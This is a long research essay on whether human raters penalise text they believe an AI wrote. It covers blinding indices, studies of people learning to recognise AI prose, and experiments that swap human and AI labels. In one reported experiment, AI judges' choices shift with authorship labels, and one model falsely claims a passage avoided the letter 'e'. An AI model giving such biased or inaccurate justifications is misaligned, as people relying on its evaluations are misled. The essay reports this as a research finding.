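The rater who scored the patients' depression was supposed to be blind to treatment. On day 8, this rater correctly identified 12 of the 17 psilocybin patients and 15 of the 17 niacin patients, or 27 out of 34. A year after treatment, the rater again got 27 right, 14 in the psilocybin group and 13 in the niacin group. The rater's scores differed significantly between the groups up to day 42 but not at one year, so a rater can guess well without producing a significant difference in scores. The guesses could still have inflated the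 early difference, especially if the rater expected the benefit to fade.

Removing the words "written by AI" from a text is like putting two drugs in identical capsules. Just as side effects can reveal which drug a patient took, style can at least sometimes reveal the source of a text to a rater who knows that a run of em dashes or a bulleted reply to a casual question suggests AI.

Raters who infer a text's source from its style are usually less certain of it than raters who see a label. Suppose a rater with λ = 1 chooses between two equally good texts and has no preference for either style. If they believe labels that identify one text as AI-written and the other as human, the difference in source belief is 1 and they choose the AI text 27% of the time. If there are no labels, and style makes them 80% sure that the AI text is AI-written and 50% sure that the human text is, the difference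 is 0.3 and they choose the AI text 43% of the time. Removing labels therefore reduces the bias even if the blinding is poor.

### How to test whether blinding worked

Researchers test blinding by asking people to guess, and usually let them answer "don't know". Bang's blinding index turns the guesses into a number for each group:

BI = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

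The blinding index runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Random guessing gives about 0. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats 0.2 or more as unblinded and −0.2 or less as a tendency to guess the opposite. These thresholds are conventions, and a trial report, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, counts anything up to 0.30 as successful blinding.

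In this invented example, two panels of raters each judge 100 AI texts and 100 human ones.

| Panel and texts | Guess "AI" | Guess "human" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, AI texts | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.35 |
| Panel 1, human texts | 20 | 65 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Panel 2, AI texts | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.35 |
| Panel 2, human texts | 60 | 25 | 15 | −0.35 |

For the AI texts, the index is (60 − 25)/100 = 0.35 in both panels, which counts as unblinded. But Panel 2's raters suspect AI everywhere and give the same answers whoever wrote the text. A researcher who didn't also ask for guesses about the human texts would wrongly conclude that these raters can recognise AI text.

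The same thing happens in medicine, where the usual error is to guess, out of hope, that the treatment is real. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 patients who had real acupuncture guessed it was real and 11 guessed it was sham. Among those who had the sham, 36 thought it was real and 9 did not. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, although the guesses barely depended on the treatment. The paper concludes that the blinding worked and proposes an index that compares the two groups directly.

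Even a perfect score on such a test would not rule out a source penalty, because the index measures how accurate raters' beliefs are, and the penalty depends on what they believe, right or wrong. A rater who confidently calls half of all texts AI at random has an index of about 0 and may still mark down every text they suspect. Human and AI texts would then have the same average, but individual writers would lose marks because the rater happened to suspect their text.

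### Guesses that follow from the result

A correct guess can also come after the judgment it seems to explain. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* (2026), a trial of a drug for people with depression who have lost the ability to feel pleasure, asked patients why they had guessed as they did. Of the 26 who correctly guessed that they were on placebo, 20 mentioned that they hadn't improved. Of the 18 who correctly guessed that they were on the drug, 11 mentioned that they had. Most of these patients had seen the outcome, or thought they had, and worked backwards. (People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, so the exact counts matter less than how often improvement came up.)

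Raters can also guess a text's origin from its quality. Suppose they know nothing about stylistic signatures and call every weak text AI and the rest human. If 60 of 100 AI texts and 40 of 100 human texts are weak, Bang's index is 0.20 for both sets, high enough for the raters to count as unblinded. Their low marks for the AI texts would still be fair. A researcher who adjusted the marks for the raters' guesses would remove a real difference in quality and report that AI and human texts were equally good.

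Trials can reduce this problem by asking for guesses about treatment early, before patients have had time to improve. Text raters have no equivalent moment because they encounter the style and content within the same few minutes. A separate group could guess the source instead, but people who give no rating can still assume that dull writing is AI-generated.

### Style can be part of the quality

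In most drug trials, the side effect that reveals the treatment is not part of the benefit. A dry mouth doesn't relieve depression, so an assessor who raises the score because of it has made a mistake. Psychedelics are a harder case because some researchers think the experience itself helps patients recover.

In text, signs of AI authorship are nearly always hard to separate from quality. A rater may guess from the headings that an AI wrote a set of instructions, but those headings may also help readers find the right step. A rater who reacts to the headings themselves, rather than to the suspected source, may be judging the writing soundly, and a developer may want to keep that judgment.

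Researchers can only partly borrow medicine's methods for keeping assessors from guessing who received the treatment. A trial can give the comparison group a substance with similar side effects and no benefit, as psilocybin researchers tried to do with niacin. An editor can replace the em dashes in AI-generated text with commas with little harm to the text, but removing the headings from a long set of instructions makes them harder to follow. If the edited version then scores lower, the raters may have noticed that it is worse.

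## Learning to recognise AI text: frequent users and a feedback experiment

Raters can tell a text's source from its style only if they know what to look for. The formula for choosing between two texts represents this knowledge as k, the amount by which each unit of stylistic signature raises a rater's belief that an AI wrote the text. A few years ago, k was close to zero for most people. It was probably negative for some stylistic habits, such as polished grammar, which people took as a sign of a human author.

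### Early studies: guesses near chance

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 workers on Mechanical Turk whether a person or a machine had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Those who read texts by GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, while those who read texts by its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. They called about two-thirds of the texts human and mostly explained their guesses by spelling, grammar and style, often citing the same feature to support opposite conclusions.

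The researchers then gave new workers one of three short lessons. The most effective lesson used three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation, but it raised accuracy only to 55%. It had more effect on how people read: the share of texts they called human fell from about 65% to 56%, and the share of their reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%. Clark and colleagues recommended giving raters such examples before they judge a text's quality, to encourage careful reading. A lesson in recognising AI text might therefore also make raters better at perceiving quality, so a later change in their preferences would not necessarily be a bias.

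Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had 4,600 people judge whether job, dating and holiday-rental profiles were written by a human or by AI. Accuracy in the main experiments was between 50% and 52%, and neither a cash incentive nor immediate feedback improved it. People made similar mistakes. They took grammatical errors and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although these were unrelated to whether a human or AI had written the profile.

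The researchers asked a separate group only whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. This group called 12.7% of the AI profiles repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. A simple rule based on their marks for nonsense and repetition identified the source 58.8% of the time, better than the people who were trying to identify it. Jakesch and colleagues also selected AI profiles with features that people associate with human authors. Readers judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. If these readers had penalised profiles they suspected were AI-generated, they would have penalised human profiles almost as often as AI ones.

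### Editors who use AI for writing

By 2025 some readers were far better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, began with five freelancers of varied backgrounds and 60 non-fiction articles. Half the articles came from American publications such as *The New York Times*. GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines and subtitles, at a similar length. For each article, the annotators judged whether it was AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had persuaded them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They received no feedback on whether they were right.

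Four of the five either did not use AI models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost everything right.

To find more people like the fifth, the researchers then tested ten freelancers who used AI often, had edited its output and worked as writers or editors. The freelancers first judged five articles that most of the original group had got wrong, and five of the ten passed by getting at least four right. These five then judged the rest of the 60 articles, and four reached the required 90% accuracy. Those four and the original high scorer became the study's five "experts".

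Because of this selection, the study shows how good some frequent users are but provides less evidence about the typical one. Six of the ten freelancers with the right background failed to qualify, though the first test was hard and some who failed it might have done well on ordinary articles. One of the four poor performers also used chatbots daily, but not for writing.

The experts' scores on the first batch are inflated because the researchers used that batch to choose the experts. The other four batches, each with 30 new human articles and 30 new AI ones, are a fairer test.

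| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught, worst to best expert | Caught by majority vote | Human articles wrongly flagged, worst expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% to 97% | 30 of 30 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% to 100% | 30 of 30 | 30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 87% to 100% | 30 of 30 | 10% |
| o1-pro | 17% to 100% | 29 of 30 | 10% |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 0% to 100% | 30 of 30 | 23% |

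The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about one article in 300, and it never flagged a human article as AI-generated. Individual experts were less reliable. One expert, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses, flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. A requester who collects one judgment per pair has no majority vote to correct such individual errors.

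### The cues that experts named

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. They mentioned grammar, originality, quotations and clarity in about a fifth to a quarter each. The less experienced annotators suspected any fancy word, whereas the experts knew particular ones, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experts also noticed lists of exactly three items and quotations in which every source sounded the same. One expert noticed that AI models use certain names often. The names Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

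The cues the experts relied on could also mislead them. When they wrongly labelled a human-written article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve".

Several of these cues are also complaints about quality. Experts described AI articles as safe and unsurprising when commenting on originality, and objected to over-explanation when commenting on clarity. One expert wrote "Sometimes I feel sorry for AI" about a GPT-4o conclusion filled with stock phrases about testaments and beacons of hope. The expert clearly found the passage ridiculous, but might have reacted the same way if a journalist had written it. Russell and colleagues did not ask which articles the experts preferred, so their study shows that k can be large but does not measure λ (the source penalty) or τ (style taste).

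### Paraphrasing and "humanising"

Disguising the AI text is an obvious way to try to restore blinding. In one batch, GPT-4o reworded its articles sentence by sentence, using people's names from the matching human article. This didn't help. The experts mentioned AI vocabulary in their explanations in 88% of cases, compared with 69.8% for the plain GPT-4o articles, perhaps because a second pass through the model added more of its characteristic words.

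For the last batch, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would escape detection by a reader who had the guidebook. Three of the five experts still caught at least 90% of the articles. They were less sure, though, and gave the lowest confidence score to 15.1% of the batch. They noticed, for example, that the model now used real people's names but attached titles such as "Dr." far more often than journalists do.

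The expert who identified none of the humanised articles as AI-generated took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. This expert mentioned formality in 83.3% of explanations for that batch, but in none for the Claude and paraphrased batches. The same expert had identified every article by Claude, so being able to recognise one model's text does not guarantee being able to recognise another's. But experienced raters may still recognise AI text after a requester removes em dashes and a few well-known AI words.

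### Teaching recognition with feedback

Russell and colleagues did not assign experience at random, so their experts may have learned from editing AI text, or they may have become editors because they already had a good ear for prose. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested learning directly in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, with an experiment on 254 native Czech speakers.

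The researchers took human texts of many kinds, from fiction to administrative prose, and gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each, asking it to continue in the same style. They then cut the AI continuation and the author's real continuation to about 100 words each and removed the formatting. This produced 672 pairs, each with an AI passage and a human passage on the same subject.

Each participant saw 17 pairs drawn at random, plus three that checked whether they were paying attention. For each pair they said which passage was easier to read, then which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the right answer after every pair, while the rest learned their results only at the end. Nobody received an explanation or a list of signs, so those with feedback had to work out for themselves what distinguished the passages.

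The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%) and the no-feedback group 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%). Each further pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5% in the feedback group, but practice made no detectable difference without feedback. A few people in the no-feedback group were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they stuck to a mistaken rule that feedback would have exposed.

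Feedback also made people's confidence more accurate. Both groups were about equally confident on average (4.2 and 4.3), but participants without feedback were right less than half the time when they gave the top confidence score of 7. Those with feedback did much better when they felt sure. This could affect a source penalty because the formula multiplies λ by the strength of the rater's belief. Before training, the most heavily penalised texts may be human ones that a rater confidently mistook for AI.

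It is unclear why feedback worked in the Czech study but not in the study by Jakesch and colleagues. The earlier study used older models and showed profiles one at a time, whereas the Czech participants could compare two passages on the same subject. Unlike Russell and colleagues, the Czech study found that people who used AI often were no better at recognising its text. Participants were asked how often they used AI but not what for, so the two results are compatible if people learn to recognise AI prose by editing it but not by asking a chatbot for recipes.

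### Which passage is easier to read?

The first question in each trial was about readability, which makes this experiment the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether recognition changes ratings. Two randomly formed groups judged passages from the same collection, but only one was learning from feedback to recognise AI text. If recognising AI text made people think less of it, the feedback group should have found the AI passages harder to read than the other group did.

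The results showed no sign of this. Participants found the GPT-4o passage easier to read than the human one in about 70% of pairs, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

Feedback changed how participants used readability. Both groups tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one, which was usually wrong. In the no-feedback group, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when participants found the human passage easier as when they found the AI passage easier. In the feedback group, they were 3.4 times as high. This difference between the groups is larger than chance would usually produce.

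Those odds can be combined with each group's overall accuracy to give rough percentages:

| Passage the participant found easier | Correct without feedback | Correct with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The human one | about 85% | about 82% |
| The AI one | about 43% | about 58% |

Almost all the improvement came from pairs in which the participant found the AI passage easier to read. Without feedback, people usually thought a person had written such a passage. This reverse inference from quality to source would protect good AI text from a source penalty, because raters wouldn't suspect that AI wrote it. With feedback, people recognised more of these passages as AI-generated. If raters do penalise AI text, learning to recognise it would therefore lower their ratings most for the AI texts they find easiest to read.

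Milička and colleagues also report that feedback made people rely less on stereotypes about style. Participants who got no feedback did better when the AI passage was more formal or more static (heavier on nouns) than the human one, as if they expected AI to write that way. In the feedback group, neither effect was statistically significant. But the two groups' estimates for formality are nearly the same, at −0.33 and −0.28, and fall on either side of the significance threshold. The evidence that feedback changed how participants used readability is stronger.

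### How much the readability result can show

Readability is only one of the things people want from a text, so someone can find the AI passage smoother and still prefer the human one because it is funnier or more surprising. Suspicion may also affect judgments of readability less than most other judgments, because a person who believes that AI writes smoothly has no reason to change their rating on learning that an AI wrote the passage. A source penalty or a change of taste could more easily affect answers to a question about which passage was better.

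The order of the questions may also have mattered. Participants judged readability before they answered the authorship question, so some may not yet have formed a belief about the source. But they knew that question was coming, and they had just answered nine questions about their attitudes to AI, so they were far more alert to the subject than someone reading normally. Whether readers suspect AI without being asked is a separate question. Some Amazon reviewers do raise the suspicion, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) does not establish how often they are right.

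The passages also contained few of the habits that annoy people. At a hundred words, they had little room for repetitive constructions, the researchers had removed the formatting, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was imitating another writer. An ordinary chatbot answer, with headings and a cheerful closing offer, might have provoked a reaction that these passages did not.

The experiment could also have missed a sizeable penalty for AI text. Suppose that λ were 1 for readability judgments, enough to cut an AI text's share of the choices from 50% to 27% when a label reveals the source. If every participant were also certain of their guess about the author, the feedback group's extra correct guesses would have lowered the share who found the AI passage easier from 70% to about 67%. Real participants were often unsure, which would make the effect smaller. With some 4,300 judgments split evenly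 between the groups, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly three points, and probably more, because each person made 17 judgments. The result counts against a dramatic loss of regard for AI text after a short lesson, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

### Newer studies and newer models

Readers' accuracy at recognising AI text ranges from chance to nearly 90% in studies published in 2026, depending on the readers and the texts. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants could not distinguish human news from news written by GPT-4o or by much smaller models. They improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly called articles fake, which the study attributes to fatigue. Paid raters judge far more than 30 texts. If fatigue makes them suspect every text equally, Δb stays the same and the suspicion does not affect their preferences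 between texts, though it could still lower scores for single texts.

Other groups did a little better than chance. *TURING* (2026) reports about 59% accuracy for 214 people judging texts in ten genres, with almost no improvement from practice. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. By contrast, the 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) averaged 87.6% across nine languages. A developer therefore can't know whether its raters recognise AI text without testing them.

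Text by the latest models still contains signs that software can find. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. When Claude Opus 5.5 read texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it named the right company 98% of the time. Rival companies' models therefore have distinct styles, which a rater comparing two AI answers might also learn. Desai and colleagues did not test human readers, who may miss patterns that a model picks up. But the models' explanations cite traits that earlier research on AI writing had described, so people can put at least some of the signs into words.

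Software could also teach readers to recognise AI text. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that explains its verdicts and proposes using it to train readers. Such training would need regular updates, because a rater who learned the signs in 2024 could be confidently wrong about a text from 2026. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) reports that "delve" became more than 15 times as common in scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024, then declined after people publicised it as a sign of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but fewer people had noticed, kept spreading. Mezeklieva points out that models learn from human writing, so they may pick up whatever writers do to sound different from them.

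### Recognition and preference in the same study

Some researchers have measured recognition and preference together without teaching anyone to recognise AI text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found that people do not always prefer human writing, particularly when they cannot clearly tell who wrote it. A source penalty would produce this pattern, because raters can only mark a text down for being AI-written if they believe it is. But the AI texts that are hardest to identify may just be better written, which would give readers good reason to like them more.

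*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 university students to compare an AI answer with a real user's answer to a question from a discussion site. On the same page, the students chose which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. The instructions told them to treat these as separate judgments, but seeing the questions together may still have made them more likely to pick the same answer for both. The study would have come much closer to testing directly whether recognition changes preference if it had given a random half of the students feedback on authorship beforehand.

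## The same text under a human or an AI label

A label reading "AI-generated" can immediately change readers' beliefs about who wrote a text, whereas feedback changes them slowly and unreliably. If a random half of participants see that label and the rest see a human one, both groups read the same words, so quality and style can't explain a difference in their ratings. Only the source belief, b, differs in the formula for choosing between two texts, so labels are the most direct way to measure λ, the source penalty.

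Researchers can also swap the labels on a pair of texts. If raters believe the labels, Δb for the AI text is 1 when the labels are correct and −1 when they are swapped. The log odds of choosing the AI text are then Δq + τΔs − λ with correct labels and Δq + τΔs + λ with swapped labels. The difference is 2λ, however good or bad the texts are.

### Thirty rewrites of a bus journey

*The human-authorship halo*, by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University, compared passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) with GPT-4's versions. Queneau's book tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin chose 30 of these, including a sonnet and a version in Cockney, and gave GPT-4 the plainest telling with a brief instruction to rewrite it in each style. In the experiment, 556 people each saw five pairs of human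 and GPT-4 passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship information and no mention of AI, others saw correct labels, and the rest saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| Labels | People choosing the AI version | AI judges choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

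People's choices moved by 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels, and the AI judges' choices moved by 34.3. This gives a label penalty, λ, of about 0.28 for people and 0.72 for the AI judges. If two texts were equally good, these penalties would cut the share choosing the one labelled AI from 50% to 43% among people and to 33% among AI judges. People also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, which suggests that some used the label as a shortcut.

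The human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so it named a celebrated author as well as saying the text was human-written. Haverals and Martin also tried the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and a label crediting "an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large each time, but they ran these checks only on AI judges, so some of the shift among people could come from respect for Queneau. The question was also narrower than a usual preference judgment, since a reader can think one passage matches a style better but like the other more.

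### One feature, two verdicts

Only the AI judges had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. In the Cockney pair, the translation of Queneau spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's version mostly relies on slang. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones, while people's choices moved by only 11.6 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the phonetic version's "deep commitment" to the accent when it was labelled as Queneau's, and Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as GPT-4's.

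Another exercise bans the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's passage broke the rule nine times, but AI judges still chose it in 64% of runs when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was labelled correctly. GPT-4o Mini's explanation for the choice included the false claim that the passage left the letter out. People chose the passage less often with the human label (18%) than with the correct one (39%). With just over 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that people excused mistakes they thought a human had made.

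In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions. In 5,846 cases, a model explained its choice between the same two passages under both correct and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in about a third of these cases. When both explanations discussed rule-following, that argument switched to supporting the other passage 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

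Almost all of these switches occurred when the choice had also changed. As Haverals and Martin acknowledge, the models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may only be justifications. Nobody asked the human participants for their reasons. It is therefore unknown whether a label makes people see the same feature differently or only sways their choice.

All 13 models showed a larger label effect than people did. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to defer to people, or that models learned from criticism of AI in their training text, but they tested neither idea. The experiments ran in 2025, and newer models may differ. A developer who uses AI judges in place of raters can avoid the label effect by not telling the judges who wrote each text.

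### Labels on everyday writing

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found larger effects in people, with much plainer material. They collected 16,200 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers, who compared human and AI versions of Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table shows the share who chose the human-written text.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
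|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a preference of "over 30%" for text labelled human, is a relative increase. Correct labels added about 15 or 16 percentage points. The same calculation as before gives a λ between 0.67 and 0.81, more than twice the value for people judging the Queneau rewrites.

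A label can change how readable people find a text, as it did when readers compared the Wikipedia introductions. The feedback experiment with Czech readers found no such change, but it could easily have missed a penalty of this size.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that "human ego" explains the preference, but they didn't test this. The workers may simply have been in a hurry. They earned 42 to 60 cents a task and had to choose between two texts of similar quality, so they could use the label to decide quickly.

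### Creative writing and a stubborn penalty

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative writing. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reversed that conclusion, drawing on 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run up to June 2024. In the typical experiment, each person read one piece and was told that either an AI or a person had written it. Ratings were on average 6.2% lower under the AI label, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

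Most of the experiments tested what would make the penalty larger or smaller. The researchers switched stories from the third person to the first and replaced human characters with animals, aliens or robots. They asked some participants to judge objective quality instead of artistry, and had others first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment and had no clear effect in the next three. A few other changes seemed to affect the penalty once, but none did so reliably.

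One experiment used prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI. Ratings fell by 0.39 points both when participants read that an AI had written the story and when they read that a person had written it with AI.

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to authenticity because it disappeared when they adjusted for how authentic participants found the writing. But they measured authenticity without varying it independently, and a reader who enjoys a story less may also call it less authentic.

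Other researchers have found the same direction of effect. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a GPT-4 story labelled either as AI-written or as the work of the novelist Jason Brown. The AI label lowered their assessment by 0.28 standard deviations. In an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, described in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), 1,682 people rated AI stories 6% higher in quality than human ones. Believing that a person had written an AI story added a further 3%, so the label had a smaller effect than the stories themselves.

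### Labels that made little difference

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults read a short ChatGPT text about nutrition. For about half of them, a note below the text said that ChatGPT had written it. The note had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, which ranged from 0.14 standard deviations lower with the note to 0.03 higher. The largest difference was in trustworthiness, rated 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without.

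But most readers missed the note. Only 41.5% of those shown it later said the text had named a source, and 35% could say the source was AI. The others saw no source, and some of them may have assumed an AI wrote the text anyway. Readers who noticed the note didn't rate the text significantly lower, though they were less willing to share it than those who had missed it. They were also better educated and knew more about nutrition, so the note may not be why they were less willing to share the text.

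Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, had 366 people in 11 countries, most with a master's degree or higher, read a blog post about food research. They varied both the real and the stated author. Stating that AI had generated the post had no significant effect on its quality rating. However, the statement included an assurance that researchers had edited the text and took full responsibility for it, which may have removed much of the reason to distrust it.

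A study of short fiction also found no clear effect of the label on ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author given, and these differences could be due to chance. Participants did believe the labels, typically guessing that the human author had spent about two and a half hours on the story and the AI six minutes.

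The gap of 0.20 points between the human and AI labels is about 4%, close to the 6.2% in the much larger series by Raj and colleagues, but this study's sample was too small to distinguish a penalty of that size from no penalty. Readers with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when it was labelled as human-written, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference.

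Labels had a small effect in the experiment closest to chatbot rating. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) had 846 people choose between a human and an AI answer to questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Despite the title, people preferred the AI answers with or without labels. Labels raised the log odds of choosing the human answer by about 0.11. The researchers calculated the margin of error by grouping respondents by gender, which leaves far too few groups for it to be reliable.

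### What separates the tasks

The table puts these results on one scale, the share of raters who would choose the text labelled AI if they would otherwise split evenly. Differences in ratings are converted to votes in the same way as the demand effects earlier.

| Experiment | Material | Alternative to the AI label | Share choosing the AI-labelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Summaries | Human label | 31% |
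| Zhu and colleagues | Introductions, persuasion | Human label | 33% to 34% |
| Abel and Johnson | Short story | Named novelist | 38% |
| Haverals and Martin (people) | Queneau rewrites | Human label | 43% |
| Todasco and Cesare | Very short stories | Human label | 44%, may be chance |
| König and colleagues, trust | Nutrition advice | No source | 44%, may be chance |
| *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* | Answers to questions | No labels | 47% |
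| König and colleagues, sharing | Nutrition advice | No source | 51%, may be chance |

Much of the apparent split between studies that found an effect and studies that didn't comes from sample size. The estimates for very short stories and for trust in nutrition advice are almost the same as the estimate for Queneau rewrites, but only the Queneau estimate is precise enough to rule out zero. The experiments without a human label were also less likely to find a penalty, because readers in the comparison group could still suspect that AI wrote the text.

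The largest effect was on news summaries, so whether the writing is creative doesn't explain why the results differ. Labels may matter most when raters notice them and have little else to go on. Zhu and colleagues put conspicuous labels on texts of similar length and quality, whereas most of König's readers overlooked a note. When the Queneau exercise had a rule to check, people appear to have used it. However, in the experiments by Raj and colleagues, asking people to judge objective quality did not reduce the penalty. No single experiment has yet varied the task, the wording of the label and its prominence.

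### From a label to a suspicion

Raters in ordinary annotation work see no such labels, so any source penalty has to come from their own suspicions, which are usually weaker. With the λ from the Queneau experiment, a rater who is 80% sure that an AI wrote one text and 50% sure about the other would choose the more suspicious text 48% of the time, compared with 43% if the two were labelled as AI and human. With a λ of 0.7, typical of Zhu and colleagues, the figures would be 45% and 33%.

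The unlabelled groups offer a rough check on whether suspicion affected raters' choices. If those raters had no idea which text was which, their choices should fall halfway between those of the two labelled groups in log odds. For the Queneau rewrites, halfway is 54.7% for the AI version and the actual figure was 55.3%, so there is no sign that raters penalised text they suspected was AI-generated. For the news summaries of Zhu and colleagues, halfway is 59.2% and the actual figure was 55.0%. Those raters had to guess which summary was human before choosing, and 57% guessed correctly. On the other two tasks, raters guessed no better than chance, and the shortfall was 1.5 points or less. This pattern would be expected if people who are looking for AI text penalise it, but a four-point gap in one task is weak evidence.

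Participants can also guess from a label what the study is about, especially when they see "human" and "AI" side by side. A weak demand cue could by itself produce the 43% for people in the Queneau experiment, but the effects in Zhu and colleagues are too large to explain that way. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, most participants saw only one label and so had less chance to guess the hypothesis, yet the penalty still appeared.

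Abel and Johnson tested whether people would act on their ratings. They stopped the story halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The label made almost no difference to either, and the researchers could rule out an effect on payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations. Even participants who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under both labels. Participants may have rated the story labelled as AI lower because that seemed the proper opinion to hold, or they may have thought it worse and still wanted to know how it ended. Either way, developers collect ratings rather than payments, so a penalty that appears only in ratings would still enter their data.

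Suspicion might lower ratings more than a label does, because a reader who detects AI behind a human byline may feel deceived, whereas a label discloses the AI use openly. Keenan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. AI-written posts scored lowest when readers were told that people had written them, and disclosing the use of AI closed the gap. Both results were significant only at a lenient 10% threshold, and the researchers didn't ask readers whether they had suspected AI use.

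## Readers' own guesses about who wrote a text

In March 2024, 830 Americans rated replies to couples with relationship problems and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written each one. The study, *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), used 18 short scenarios from couple therapy. Thirteen experts, mostly clinical psychologists, wrote the human replies, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT. For each scenario, the study used one human reply and one ChatGPT reply, both chosen by vote, and showed participants one of the two at random.

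Participants scored each reply on five seven-point items, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, so totals could run from 5 to 35. Only then did they guess the author. They recognised therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, little better than chance. ChatGPT's replies scored higher overall, at 27.72 against 26.12, but the scores differed far more by what readers believed:

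| Real author | Readers who guessed "therapist" | Readers who guessed "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

ChatGPT's replies scored 4.5 points higher when readers attributed them to a therapist than when they attributed them to ChatGPT. For therapists' replies, the gap was 6.1 points. This looks like a source penalty, because each comparison includes only one kind of author, so a real difference between ChatGPT and therapists can't explain it. Hatch and colleagues suggest it may reflect "technophobia" about ChatGPT acting as a therapist. They ran this analysis after noticing the pattern in the data, so they interpret it cautiously.

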